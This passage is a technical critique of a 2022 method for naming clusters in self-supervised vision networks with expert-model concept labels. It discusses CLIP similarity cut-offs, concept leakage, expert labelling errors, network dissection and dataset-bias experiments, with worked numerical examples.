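Systematic errors, by contrast, can make a cluster *easier* to predict. Suppose the segmenter labels a few pixels "snow" whenever an object stands in front of a plain white background, and the network has a cluster of such product photographs. Keeping every predicted class gives the whole cluster a "snow" label. Requiring a minimum area would remove this false label but make the cluster harder to predict, so a researcher choosing the threshold that gives the best prediction would reject the minimum area.

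Testing on new images would not reveal the mistake. Laina and colleagues test their linear model on a held-out 20% of the images, which shows whether it has merely memorised its training images. But the segmenter makes the same "snow" error on both sets, so the false label predicts the cluster equally well in the test.

The comparison between networks is probably more reliable than the names of individual clusters, since all the networks share the same labels. But a rule chosen because it works well for one network's clusters could favour that network. Choosing the rule on a sample of hand-labelled photographs, before looking at any clusters, would avoid both problems.

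### The 0.5 rule for CLIP

The 2022 rule for photographic style uses a cut-off of 0.5 for the dot product of two vectors of length one. This dot product is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so the cut-off corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. CLIP's vectors for matching images and texts are usually further apart than that.

*Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) describes why. Before training, CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate narrow cones, and training does not fully bring them together. A matching image and text have a higher cosine similarity than a mismatched pair, but it is still far below 1. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of 30.48 for COCO photographs and their captions after multiplying each cosine by a constant. If that constant is CLIP's usual 100, the average cosine is about 0.30, an angle of about 72 degrees. A general phrase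 such as "a portrait" may well score lower than these captions, which describe particular photographs.

In *Viral Images*, a study of old newspapers, Buccalon, Sun and Lee (2026) needed a much lower cut-off for a similar task. They found 1,910 clusters of reprinted photographs, averaged the CLIP vectors in each cluster and compared the averages with eight phrases, including "portrait", "building" and "animal". To decide when a cluster matched none of the phrases, they fitted two overlapping bell curves to the scores, one for good matches and one for poor ones. This gave a cut-off of 0.2485, which they lowered to 0.24 after seeing that many clusters of advertisements had ambiguous labels. At that value, 13% of the clusters went into the "other" class, whereas a cut-off of 0.5 would probably have put all of them there.

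Even a cut-off of 0.24 does not work in general. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), which used CLIP to search for driving scenes, found that the range of scores depends on the phrase, regardless of how well the images match it. It therefore set a separate cut-off for each phrase.

Laina and colleagues may have rescaled the scores without mentioning it. CLIP's usual classification procedure multiplies the cosines by 100 and converts them into shares, as a forced-choice classifier does. A cut-off of 0.5 would make sense for these shares. In the French horn example, "soft background" scored 0.27 and "portrait" 0.26. If the other six sentences each scored 0.22, the share for "soft background" would be

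e²⁷ / (e²⁷ + e²⁶ + 6e²²) ≈ 0.71

The photograph would then get a "soft background" label instead of the "background" label it gets under the rule as written. Without the code, we can't tell from the page for *Quantized Reverse Probing* which rule Laina and colleagues used.

If Laina and colleagues followed the written rule, most, perhaps nearly all, of the images may have fallen into the background class. They concluded that image quality has no significant effect on the clusters, and adding the style, text and sentiment labels changed their main score by no more than half a point for any of seven networks. But a label with the same value for almost every image cannot help to predict clusters, even if the networks respond to blur or grain. The blurry and grainy clusters in the 2020 study with human participants suggest that image quality can matter. The finding of no significant effect is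 therefore weak evidence until someone repeats the test with a suitable cut-off.

### Keeping the scores

Using the experts' scores directly avoids having to choose cut-offs. With a cut-off of 0.5, a yes-or-no label treats scores of 0.51 and 0.99 as the same but separates 0.49 from 0.51. Because the label is calculated from the score, it can't contain more information about an image's cluster than the score does. With scores, the distant kites at 0.35 would still be distinguishable from pictures with no kite.

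A detector's score can depend on things other than the concept it is named for. Suppose two clusters of equal size contain only photographs of dogs, close up in one and far away in the other. The detector gives the close dogs 0.95 and the distant dogs 0.60. Every photograph contains a dog, so the true "dog" label cannot separate the clusters, but the score separates them perfectly. A researcher could conclude that the first cluster is more about dogs, when the difference is how large the dogs appear. Soon and Hsieh's results for large and small objects suggest that this could easily happen.

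Researchers call this *leakage*. They have studied it mostly in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a set of named concepts from an image and then classify the image using only those concepts. *CBM-Bench* (2026) measures leakage for each concept as

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ is the predicted concept, c its true value and y the class. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the class. If cluster numbers replace classes, the uncertainty for the two dog clusters is one bit. The score removes all of it and the true label none, so leakage is 1, the maximum.

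Leakage can be large enough to make concept names almost irrelevant. *VLG-CBM* (2024) replaced the named concepts with random mixtures of a network's features, which have no meaning. On ImageNet, classifiers using between 5 and 30 of these mixtures per class reached an average accuracy of 62.0%, compared with 74.0% for concepts learned from a detector's labels. With five per class, accuracy fell to 41.5% for the random mixtures but was still 73.2% for the detector-based concepts. The paper also proves that random mixtures can reproduce any linear classifier built on the original features when there are at least as many mixtures as features.

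That proof does not apply directly to expert labels, because the random mixtures came from the same network as the classifier's features, while experts are separate networks. Still, 1,343 graded scores could contain a lot of information about size, lighting and composition that isn't reflected in any of their names. Allowing only a few concepts per cluster would limit this.

In another test, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffled the concept labels between images before training. Each concept was as common as before, but its labels were no longer related to the images. A model that still classifies accurately after such training must be getting its information from somewhere other than the concepts. A label-free concept bottleneck model showed strong leakage of this kind, which the study attributes to its continuous scores.

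Yes-or-no labels reduce leakage but do not eliminate it. With a cut-off of 0.5, both dog clusters get a 1 and nothing leaks. With a cut-off of 0.8, only the close dogs get a 1, and the label leaks as much as the score did. Each yes-or-no label can carry at most one bit of information, but that bit may describe size instead of whether a dog is present.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) uses a test that would work for both kinds of label. It trains one linear classifier on the true concept labels and another on the predicted ones, then compares their results. To apply this test to clusters, researchers would have a few thousand photographs labelled by hand, then predict the clusters once from these labels and once from the experts' outputs. If the experts' outputs predicted the clusters better, they would probably contain information beyond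 the named concepts. Researchers could use the same photographs to test whether keeping every class from the COCO segmenter worked best because the labels were more accurate or because their errors helped to identify the clusters.

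## Errors experts make on unfamiliar images

Experts tend to make more mistakes on images unlike those they learned from. This is a clear risk for the 2022 texture expert, which was trained only on close-ups. A confidence threshold can't filter out mistakes that an expert makes with high confidence. Laina and colleagues accept that their labels contain errors but call this noise "small compared to the noise in the correlation" between concepts and representations, without giving a measurement to support this.

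### What random errors cost

Suppose a network sorts images into two clusters of equal size. Every image in one cluster contains a dog and no image in the other does. The true "dog" label then removes all uncertainty about the cluster, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If an expert gets a share e of the labels wrong at random, in both directions, the information falls to

I = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

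An error rate of 1% leaves 0.92 bits, 10% leaves 0.53 and 20% leaves 0.28. In this example the expert's errors cause the whole loss, because the relation between the concept and the clusters has no noise.

The assumption is more accurate when concept and cluster match loosely. If 80% of the images in one cluster contain a dog and 20% of those in the other do, the true labels provide only 0.278 bits of information about the cluster, 0.722 bits less than if the match were perfect. Random errors in 10% of the labels reduce this to 0.173 bits. This further loss of 0.105 bits is small compared with 0.722, as Laina and colleagues assume, but it is 38% of the information the true labels provided. The assumption is least safe for concepts that match a cluster closely, which are the ones a researcher would use as names.

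For a rare concept, false detections make the label less informative than misses at the same rate. Suppose a concept appears in every image of one of 1,000 equal-sized clusters, and in no other images. If the expert misses the concept in 10% of these images and makes no false detections, the label loses 13% of its information about whether an image belongs to the cluster. If the expert also wrongly reports the concept in 10% of all other images, the loss rises to 78%. A detector would rarely make that many false detections of one class, but a texture classifier that must always return a word might.

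### Pixel overlap and presence

Published accuracy figures for experts often don't measure how well they detect whether a concept is present in an image. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a segmenter instead of Broden's human labels to name single units. It reports the segmenter's accuracy as intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover. The mean IoU was 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. The segmenter chose among 335 object classes but only 25 materials, which may partly explain why it scored lower on objects.

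These figures are a serious concern for a study that compares regions, as that one did, but they are much less informative about presence labels. Suppose 100 photographs out of 1,000 show a boat, and each boat covers 5,000 pixels. One segmenter marks half of every boat and nothing else. Its IoU for boats is 50%, yet all 1,000 of its presence labels are correct. Another segmenter marks every boat perfectly but adds ten stray "boat" pixels to each of the other 900 photographs. Its IoU is 98%, but 90% of its "yes" labels are wrong. The 2022 rule of keeping every class that the COCO segmenter predicts is vulnerable to this second fault.

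Laina and colleagues doubted their sentiment classifier but reported no accuracy figures for any of their experts on ImageNet. Researchers could partly check the experts against ImageNet's existing human labels. For example, ImageNet and the object detector both have a class for French horns, so the share of ImageNet's French horn photographs in which the detector finds one estimates its recall. But they can't use the same labels to count false detections, because a photograph labelled "volleyball" may also contain a French horn.

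### The ObjectNet test

The 2022 study includes one test on unfamiliar images. Laina and colleagues trained *reverse probes*, linear models that predict an image's cluster from its concept labels, on ImageNet photographs. They used only the experts' labels, not ImageNet's own. They then applied the same probes to ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects at odd angles and in unusual places. The table shows how often the probe's first choice matched the cluster that K-means assigned to the photograph's feature vector.

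| Network | ImageNet (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v2 | 40.3 | 12.7 |
| MoCHi | 41.0 | 12.6 |
| SwAV | 45.7 | 17.7 |
| OBoW | 46.9 | 12.2 |
| DeepCluster-v2 | 47.2 | 19.7 |
| SeLa-v2 | 47.6 | 20.6 |

Laina and colleagues conclude that there is a "domain gap", meaning that the two collections differ in ways that affect the result. The test cannot identify the cause. The experts may have mislabelled the unusual photographs, and the networks may also have put them in unexpected clusters. If a network groups a chair lying on its side with ladders, a correct "chair" label will lead the probe to the wrong cluster. ObjectNet may be harder even without mistakes, since household objects probably fall into a few similar clusters that are difficult to tell apart.

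All six networks were tested with the same concept labels, so wrong labels alone can't explain why OBoW and DeepCluster-v2 were 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but 7.5 points apart on ObjectNet. Their clusters must differ in some relevant way, though the difference may only be that OBoW's clusters depend more on concepts that the experts get wrong.

Human concept labels for a few thousand ObjectNet photographs would help separate these causes. If the probes did nearly as well with the human labels as they had on ImageNet, expert errors would be the main cause of the drop. If accuracy stayed near 12–21%, the clusters would be the more likely cause.

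### Detectors as judges of generated images

Better evidence comes from text-to-image generation, where people have judged the same images as a detector. GenEval, a 2023 benchmark, gives image generators 553 prompts, such as "a photo of a backpack", and uses a detector trained on COCO to check whether the requested objects are in the picture. Its results matched human judgement for 83% of images from the generators of the time.

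*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with eight generators released since 2022 and collected 23,226 human judgements. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the oldest, the GenEval score was 44.8% and the human score was 42.5%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the newest, the GenEval score was 75.4% and the human score was 93.1%. The detector stayed the same while the generated images changed. The 17.7-point gap is a net figure, so any images wrongly passed would have offset some of those wrongly failed.

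The detector causes only part of the gap. GenEval checks colours with CLIP and positions by comparing bounding boxes, so it may fail a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. But *DynEval* (2026) reports that the detector also often misses clearly visible objects, in both real photographs and generated images. In *EPIC* (2026), GPT-5.5 re-examined pictures that GenEval had failed and accepted all three that came from single-object prompts. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) still reports GenEval scores obtained with the detector.

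The mistakes are also unevenly spread. According to *Echo-4o* (2025), the detector frequently rejects correct pictures of a "green hotdog" because hot dogs are rarely green. If a network had a cluster of images of oddly coloured food, the experts might well leave most of them unlabelled, and a researcher could conclude that the images had no object in common.

### Objects without a name on the list

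An expert with a fixed list of classes has no correct label for an object outside that list. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains that training can include a "background" class, but it cannot teach a detector to reject kinds of object that nobody anticipated. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, found that detectors report such objects as known ones, often with very high confidence. ImageNet includes many animals that COCO lacks, so unlisted objects must be common in the 2022 study.

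Detectors that accept any phrase have a similar weakness, because the user still supplies a finite list of phrases. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, tested seven such detectors on 4,952 COCO photographs. For each photograph, they removed the names of all its labelled objects from the list, so every detection was an error. The detectors produced between 20 and 300 errors per photograph. This test applied no minimum score, and most users would discard many of these detections. But when Miller and colleagues chose a minimum score that kept 95% of the correct detections from a normal test, only 5.9% to 21.9% of the detections above it were correct.

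Errors of this kind often affect whole groups of similar images. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, searched a collection of billions of web images for cases where a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, wrongly confirmed that an object was present. For each error, they retrieved similar images and checked whether the model repeated the mistake. With three models and 380 kinds of object, they found more than 19,000 clusters of errors, containing about 950,000 images. One model wrongly reported water cannons in pictures of fireboats, ptarmigans on bare mountainsides and cellos in pictures of sheet music. Because the search targeted mistakes, the totals don't measure how often they occur. But an expert can give a whole group of similar images the same wrong label, and a self-supervised network might well put those images in one cluster.

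### Random, systematic and shared errors

How an expert's errors affect the match between labels and clusters depends on which images they occur on. *Random errors* are unrelated to image content. *Systematic errors* recur on images of a certain kind. *Shared errors* are systematic errors on images that the network under study also confuses, so the expert's wrong label agrees with the network's grouping.

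Suppose a collection has 500 photographs of cellos and 500 of guitars, and 100 of the guitar photographs also show sheet music. The network puts these 100 in one cluster with the cellos, and puts the other 400 guitar photographs in a second cluster. The table compares four experts that label the photographs "cello" or "not cello".

| Expert's errors | Information about the cluster (bits) |
|---|---|
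| None | 0.61 |
| 10% of labels wrong at random | 0.34 |
| 100 guitars in cases labelled "cello", all from the second cluster | 0.26 |
| The 100 guitars with sheet music labelled "cello" | 0.97 |

The last three experts have the same error rate. Random errors and errors about guitar cases weaken the match, but the shared errors make it perfect, so the labels remove all 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the cluster. A researcher would name the first cluster "cello", although a sixth of its photographs show guitars and the real criterion may be closer to "classical music".

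Whether vision networks really do fail on the same images is a question that Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, studied with a measure called *error consistency*:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp), where c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of two systems, c_obs is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and c_exp is the share expected by chance. If both systems have 80% accuracy, c_exp is 68%, so a c_obs of 90% gives a κ of 0.69.

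Some of the test images combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. On these, error consistency (κ) averaged 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person, but 0.711 between ResNet-50 and another network, CORnet-S. The highest value in the study, 0.793, was between an 18-layer network and a 121-layer one. All of these networks had learned from ImageNet's labels. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 such networks with eight self-supervised ones, including MoCo-v2, SimCLR and PIRL, which Laina and colleagues also examined. Errors were as consistent between the two groups as within each group.

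This makes shared errors likely, but it doesn't prove that they inflate the match. *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out that κ ignores what the wrong answer was. On very noisy images, the supervised ResNet-50 mostly answered "knife" while three self-supervised networks mostly answered "clock", and κ counts such errors as agreement when they fall on the same image. The self-supervised networks also needed a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels to give any answer, which may have made their errors more like those of the supervised networks.

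The experiments on texture are more direct evidence. When an image combines a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, most networks of both kinds tend to rely on the skin. An expert with the same tendency would label the image "elephant", and a self-supervised network would probably place it near real elephants, so the wrong label would count as a successful match.

Shared training images seem to make the problem worse. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) found that two designs trained on the same images usually share more errors than one design trained on two different sets of images. Around the time of the 2022 study, detectors and segmenters usually started from filters trained on ImageNet, and most of the self-supervised networks in the study had also learned from ImageNet. A very different kind of expert might share fewer errors with these networks.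 In *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023), classifiers built from image generators made errors more like those of people than ordinary classifiers did.

### Checking a sample by hand

People are the best available independent check on the expert models' labels, because their errors differ from those of networks. *LAION-C* (2025) measured error consistencies of only 0.15 to 0.45 between people and newer models. Reviewers have to estimate error rates separately inside and outside each cluster, since a single rate for the whole collection can hide the errors that gave a cluster the wrong name.

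An expert's errors can make the wrong concept seem to explain a cluster. Suppose an expert finds a "water cannon" in 80% of the 1,280 photographs in a cluster of fireboats, and in 1% of the remaining 1.28 million photographs. Only 5% of the "water cannon" labels in the cluster are correct, compared with 70% of those elsewhere. This is easy to miss because 65% of the labels are correct overall, which seems tolerable for a rare object, and a random sample of 100 would include only about seven from the cluster. If the expert missed no water cannons, they actually appear in 4% of the cluster and 0.7% of the other photographs. The concept is still more common in the cluster, but it is too rare there to explain why these images are grouped together.

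To measure an expert's errors on unfamiliar images, a researcher would draw four samples for each proposed name, taking photographs with and without the label from both inside and outside the cluster. People would then judge whether each photograph shows the concept, without knowing the expert's label or the cluster. If the true error rate in a sample is 10%, checking 100 photographs estimates it to within about six percentage points, with 95% confidence. Four samples of 100 for each of 50 randomly chosen clusters would take 20,000 judgements. Missed objects outside the cluster are the hardest to estimate, because 100 photographs without the label will probably contain no example of a rare concept.

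The instructions given to annotators should match the expert's conventions. For example, the object detector uses only the most specific word. For the texture classifier, annotators need to be able to say that no word fits.

Recording why each label is wrong also helps. *UniGenBench++* (2025) compared an automatic judge of generated images with the majority vote of five people on 1,200 items. The judge disagreed with the majority on 168 items (14%), and the researchers assigned each disagreement one main cause. In an audit of concept labels, doing the same would show whether the errors in a cluster have something in common. If most of the false "water cannon" labels are on fireboats, "fireboat" is a better name for the cluster.

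## What is lost when positions are discarded

Even correct presence labels leave out the positions, sizes and numbers of the things in an image. If a network groups images by any of these, no presence label can name that criterion directly.

### Different pictures with the same labels

If every expert works perfectly and the two photographs in each row below share the same setting, their concept vectors are identical.

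| First photograph | Second photograph | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| A dog on the far side of a lawn | The same dog close up on the lawn | Size |
| A harbour with one boat | The same harbour with forty boats | Count |
| A cup at the left edge of a table | The cup at the right edge | Position |
| A man holding a French horn | A man standing beside a French horn | Relation |

Any model that predicts clusters from these vectors must predict the same cluster for both photographs in each row. If the network puts them in different clusters, at least one prediction is wrong.

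Whether a network can separate such pairs depends partly on how it builds its feature vector. ResNet-50 averages each unit's activations over 7 × 7 positions. Suppose a unit's activation is 8 wherever there is a dog and 0 elsewhere. A distant dog that fills one position gives an average of 8/49, or 0.16, and a close-up that fills 30 positions gives 4.9. The vector therefore contains information about both size and count, although this unit alone could not distinguish thirty small dogs from one large one.

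Averaging removes most of the information about position. The cup contributes the same amount at either edge of the table, so the two images' vectors differ only if some units respond differently near one side of the picture. The horn pair is easier to tell apart, because a hand around brass tubing is a local pattern that a unit can respond to wherever it occurs.

Self-supervised training may remove some of these differences. A network trained to give two crops of one photograph similar vectors must represent a whole dog and its enlarged head in much the same way. But information about counts seems to survive. Laina and colleagues cite earlier work by Van Horn and others in which self-supervised networks matched or outperformed a supervised one on tasks that involved context and counting.

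A segmentation mask can provide information that a presence label leaves out. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023) trained a network to separate COCO images with a person labelled "female" from those with a person labelled "male". Every image contained a person, so a "person" bit would be 1 for all of them and could not distinguish the two groups. When only the person's segmentation mask was visible, the network still performed well above chance. The mask shows the person's outline, size, pose and place in the frame, and the network could have used any of these.

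In real collections, other labels often give indirect clues to size or position. A close-up of a dog may leave no grass in the frame, so the "grass" bit changes with the dog's size. *REVISE*, a 2020 tool for finding bias in image collections, found that aeroplanes in COCO are frequently large, because more of the photographs show them close up on the ground than far away in the sky. If a network had a cluster of large aeroplanes, a linear model could predict it fairly well from labels such as "pavement", but a researcher who read the model's weights would name the cluster after the ground instead of the size.

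### How network dissection uses positions

*Network dissection*, the method that Bau and colleagues developed in 2017 to name single units, compares positions directly. It treats each unit as if it were a segmenter for one concept and measures how well it does that job:

1. Run the network on every image in the probe dataset and store the unit's activation at each position.
2. Find the cut-off T that only the top 0.5% of all these activations exceed, over all positions in all images.
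3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image and mark the region where the activation is at least T.
4. Compare the marked regions with the regions that show each concept.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), added up over the whole dataset:

IoU(k, c) = Σ |Mₖ(x) ∩ L꜀(x)| / Σ |Mₖ(x) ∪ L꜀(x)|

Here Mₖ(x) is the region of image x that unit k marks, and L꜀(x) is the region that shows concept c. The sums include only images with at least one label of the same kind as c, so a photograph without material labels does not count against "wood". A unit counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the unit takes the name of the one with the highest IoU.

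The grid below shows a unit's activations on a photograph of a dog on grass. The dog fills the eight cells in bold, and its head is on the left.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Row 2** | 2 | **9** | **7** | **3** | **1** | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 1 | **8** | **6** | **2** | **1** | 0 |
| **Row 4** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

With a cut-off of 5, the unit marks five cells. Four lie on the dog and one lies on the grass above it. The marked region and the dog together cover nine cells, so the IoU for "dog" is 4/9, or 0.44. Now suppose the dataset also contains a mirror image of the photograph, in which the dog faces right, and the unit again responds to the head.

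| Concept | IoU, first photograph | IoU, both photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 4/9 = 0.44 | 8/18 = 0.44 |
| Left half of a dog | 4/5 = 0.80 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Right half of a dog | 0/9 = 0 | 4/14 = 0.29 |
| Grass | 1/20 = 0.05 | 2/40 = 0.05 |

The best name is "left half of a dog" when only the first photograph is used, but "dog" when both are used, because the unit responds to the head, which is on a different side in each photograph. "Grass" passes the 0.04 cut-off in either case because of one stray cell per picture, so taking only the best match matters a lot when the cut-off is this low.

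The cut-off is low partly because the marked area has a fixed size. If a unit marks a share a of all positions and a concept covers a share q, the IoU can't exceed the smaller share divided by the larger. With a at 0.5%, a concept that covers 0.1% of all positions can reach at most 0.2, even if the unit marks every one of them. A concept that covers more than 12.5% can't reach 0.04 at all. A unit that responded perfectly to walls or sky might therefore get no name, or the name of something smaller that often appears in the same place. (These limits are approximate, since the sums leave out some images.)

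The maps are also coarse. In VGG-16, a network that Bau and colleagues dissected later, the last convolutional layer has 14 × 14 positions for an image of 224 × 224 pixels, so each position corresponds to a block of 16 × 16 pixels and can't follow the outline of a bicycle. The best bus and aeroplane units that Zhou and colleagues found had IoU values above 0.25. Raising or lowering the 0.04 IoU cut-off for naming a unit changed how many units were named but not how the networks ranked.

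Keeping only the best match can hide what a unit does. One unit in GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, responded to both horses and dogs, and another responded to white ellipsoids and jets. Relations are also a problem, because no region in the probe dataset is labelled "on". A unit that responded only to dogs on sofas would probably get the name "dog", with a low score because it did not respond to other dogs.

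### From human outlines to a segmenter

The 2020 version of the method by Bau and colleagues used a segmenter in place of Broden's human labels, and it differs from the 2017 version in several other ways.

| | 2017 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of object regions | People | A segmenter trained on ADE20K |
| Concepts | 1,197 | 1,825 |
| Positions above a unit's cut-off | 0.5% | 1% |
| Position words | Dropped ("left", "top") | Four halves for every object |

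Doubling the share of marked positions also doubles the area that a nameable concept can cover, from 12.5% to 25% of all positions.

To find units that respond to parts of objects, the 2020 study added four concepts for each object class: the top, bottom, left and right half of the object's bounding box. The 335 object classes give 1,340 halves, presumably most of the 1,452 parts in the study's vocabulary. The halves describe position within an object, as in the dog example, not within the picture, so a unit that responded to anything in the left half of the picture would still have no suitable name.

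With a segmenter, researchers can dissect a network on any images, including ones that a network has generated. The 2020 study used held-out photographs from Places-365 to examine VGG-16, which had been trained to classify scenes. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. However, the segmenter's outlines are rough, so a low IoU may result from errors in the outlines or from a poor match between the unit and the concept.

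One of these units, unit 150, is a fairly good sign that an aeroplane is present, although the region it marks fits the aeroplane badly. Its IoU with "airplane" was only 9.0%. Bau and colleagues then ignored position and took only the unit's highest activation anywhere in each image. On ImageNet, a simple threshold on that value separated the two aeroplane classes from all other classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A presence label would have captured most of what this unit is useful for, but it would not have shown whether the unit responds to the aeroplane itself or to the runway underneath. Even a rough overlap gives some evidence about that.

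### Do people agree with the names?

Bau and colleagues tested the 2017 network dissection names on a version of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained to recognise scenes. Paid raters saw fifteen images with a unit's most active regions highlighted and judged whether a word or short phrase described most of those regions. Some phrases came from network dissection and others from people who had looked at the same unit, and the raters did not know which.

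The test covered only units for which raters had already accepted a human-written description. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, that was 194 of 256 units. Raters found 71% of the network dissection names descriptive, compared with 91% of the human-written ones. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The extended study by Zhou and colleagues gives the conv5 results for each kind of concept:

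| Kind of concept | Units | Human-written names | Network dissection names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 114 | 90% | 75% |
| Texture | 23 | 96% | 39% |
| Scene | 21 | 81% | 86% |
| Part | 16 | 88% | 75% |
| Colour | 12 | 100% | 67% |
| Material | 8 | 100% | 75% |

The lack of position information may contribute to the poor result for textures. Broden's texture labels apply to whole images, so the "region" for a texture is the entire picture, and the overlap contains almost no information about where the unit responds. But scene labels also apply to whole images, and scene names did better than the human-written ones, though on only 21 units. Vocabulary probably matters as well. For one unit in an earlier layer, people wrote "windows" and the method chose "chequered". Both describe a grid of panes, but a rater who sees fifteen buildings will prefer "windows".

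The 71% leaves out the 62 conv5 units that people could not name convincingly, so it is not an estimate for all units.

### Rotating the units

Naming single units makes sense only if they are more meaningful than random mixtures of units. They might not be, since a network could spread its concepts over many units. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating the 256 numbers that AlexNet's conv5 layer produces at each position. A rotation replaces each number with a weighted mixture of all 256, using weights that preserve all lengths and angles. This loses no information, because later layers could undo the rotation exactly.

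After a random rotation, the number of different concepts that matched at least one unit fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller drops. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two versions of AlexNet, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of matched concepts fell in both.

They also checked that the rotated numbers were about as useful by freezing the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retraining its top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one. A network can therefore work about as well without units that match named concepts.

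The test has a consequence for clusters that is easy to overlook. K-means uses only the distances between vectors, and a rotation Q leaves these unchanged:

‖Qa − Qb‖ = ‖a − b‖

Rotating a network's features would remove most of its unit names but leave its clusters exactly the same. Averaging over positions does not affect this, because the average of rotated vectors is the rotation of their average. Laina and colleagues rescaled each number to the same spread before clustering, so in their procedure the rotation would have to come after the rescaling. A network with few nameable units may therefore still form clusters that are easy to name. Dissection and presence labels describe different aspects of a network, so neither result can replace the other.

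### Guessing which collection an image came from

How much information is lost when positions are discarded is hard to measure on clusters, because nobody knows the true criterion. Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, studied a similar problem in which the groups are known. They trained a classifier to guess which of three large image collections an image came from, then repeated the task with versions of the images that each kept only one kind of information. In one experiment, they predicted the collection from presence labels, much as a reverse probe predicts the cluster.

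The collections were YFCC, a set of photographs uploaded to Flickr, and two sets of filtered web images, CC and DataComp. The researchers used a million images from each for training and 10,000 for testing. Most experiments used the same convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What the classifier received | Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.0% |
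| Patches of 16 × 16 pixels, shuffled in a fixed order | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 81.2% |
| The same patches in random order | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 80.1% |
| Object contours, without names | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 73.2% |
| Estimated depth of every pixel | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 73.1% |
| Segmentation map, 150 classes | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 69.8% |
| Paragraph-long caption | Sentence model | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | Sentence model | 63.8% |
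| Labelled boxes, 1,203 classes | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 61.9% |
| Presence bits, LVIS objects | Logistic regression | 52.4% |
| Presence bits, ADE20K objects | Logistic regression | 52.4% |
| Single pixels in random order | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 52.2% |
| Presence bits, ImageNet objects | Logistic regression | 52.0% |
| Average colour of the image | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 48.5% |

Every transformed version came from an expert model or a simple calculation. The boxes came from a detector trained on LVIS, a dataset with 1,203 object classes, and the segmentation maps came from a model trained on ADE20K. For the presence bits, Zeng and colleagues recorded whether each class appeared in an image, regardless of how many objects or pixels it had. They then fitted a logistic regression, a linear model that adds up one weight per bit for each collection.

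Several checks suggest that the accuracies reflect real differences between the collections. When the researchers drew three imitation collections from the boxes or edges of YFCC alone, test accuracy stayed at 33%, the level expected from guessing. Four different networks, with between 4.8 and 27.8 million parameters, scored between 59.8% and 61.7% on the labelled boxes. Using a much smaller detector to draw the boxes lowered accuracy by only 0.7 points. However, Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that there is still a risk. If an expert's training images resemble one of the three collections, the expert may behave differently on that collection, and the classifier could detect this.

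Presence bits clearly do worse than maps or boxes. Accuracy from the ADE20K classes is 69.8% with full maps and 52.4% with presence bits, a gap of 17.4 points. For the LVIS classes, the gap between boxes and bits is 9.5 points. Both gaps combine two effects, so they don't measure only the loss from discarding positions.

The boxes and maps went to a deep network, while the presence bits went to a linear model, which cannot freely use combinations of objects. Suppose half the pictures in one collection show both a dog and a person and the other half show neither, while in a second collection half show only a dog and half show only a person. Each object appears in half of each collection, so logistic regression gives both bits a weight of zero and is right half of the time. A small neural network could separate the collections perfectly from the same two bits, without any positions.

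Accuracy depends on the model and the input format as well as the information in the input. Zeng and colleagues also gave paragraph-long captions to GPT-4o, with 360 labelled captions as examples, and it identified the collection 52.9% of the time. The sentence model, which they had trained on far more captions, reached 66.1% on the same kind of input, a difference of 13.2 points. Giving ConvNeXt-Tiny the segmentation map as 150 yes-or-no layers instead of one coloured image lowered its accuracy to 67.6%, although both formats contain the same information.

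A fairer test would keep ConvNeXt-Tiny and remove one property of the boxes at a time. Researchers could move every box to a random place, then make all boxes the same size, then delete duplicates of the same class. The final version would show only which classes are present, and the loss at each step would be due to position, size or count alone. The reverse probe used by Laina and colleagues is also linear, so a cluster it predicts badly may depend on a combination of concepts rather than on something the labels left out.

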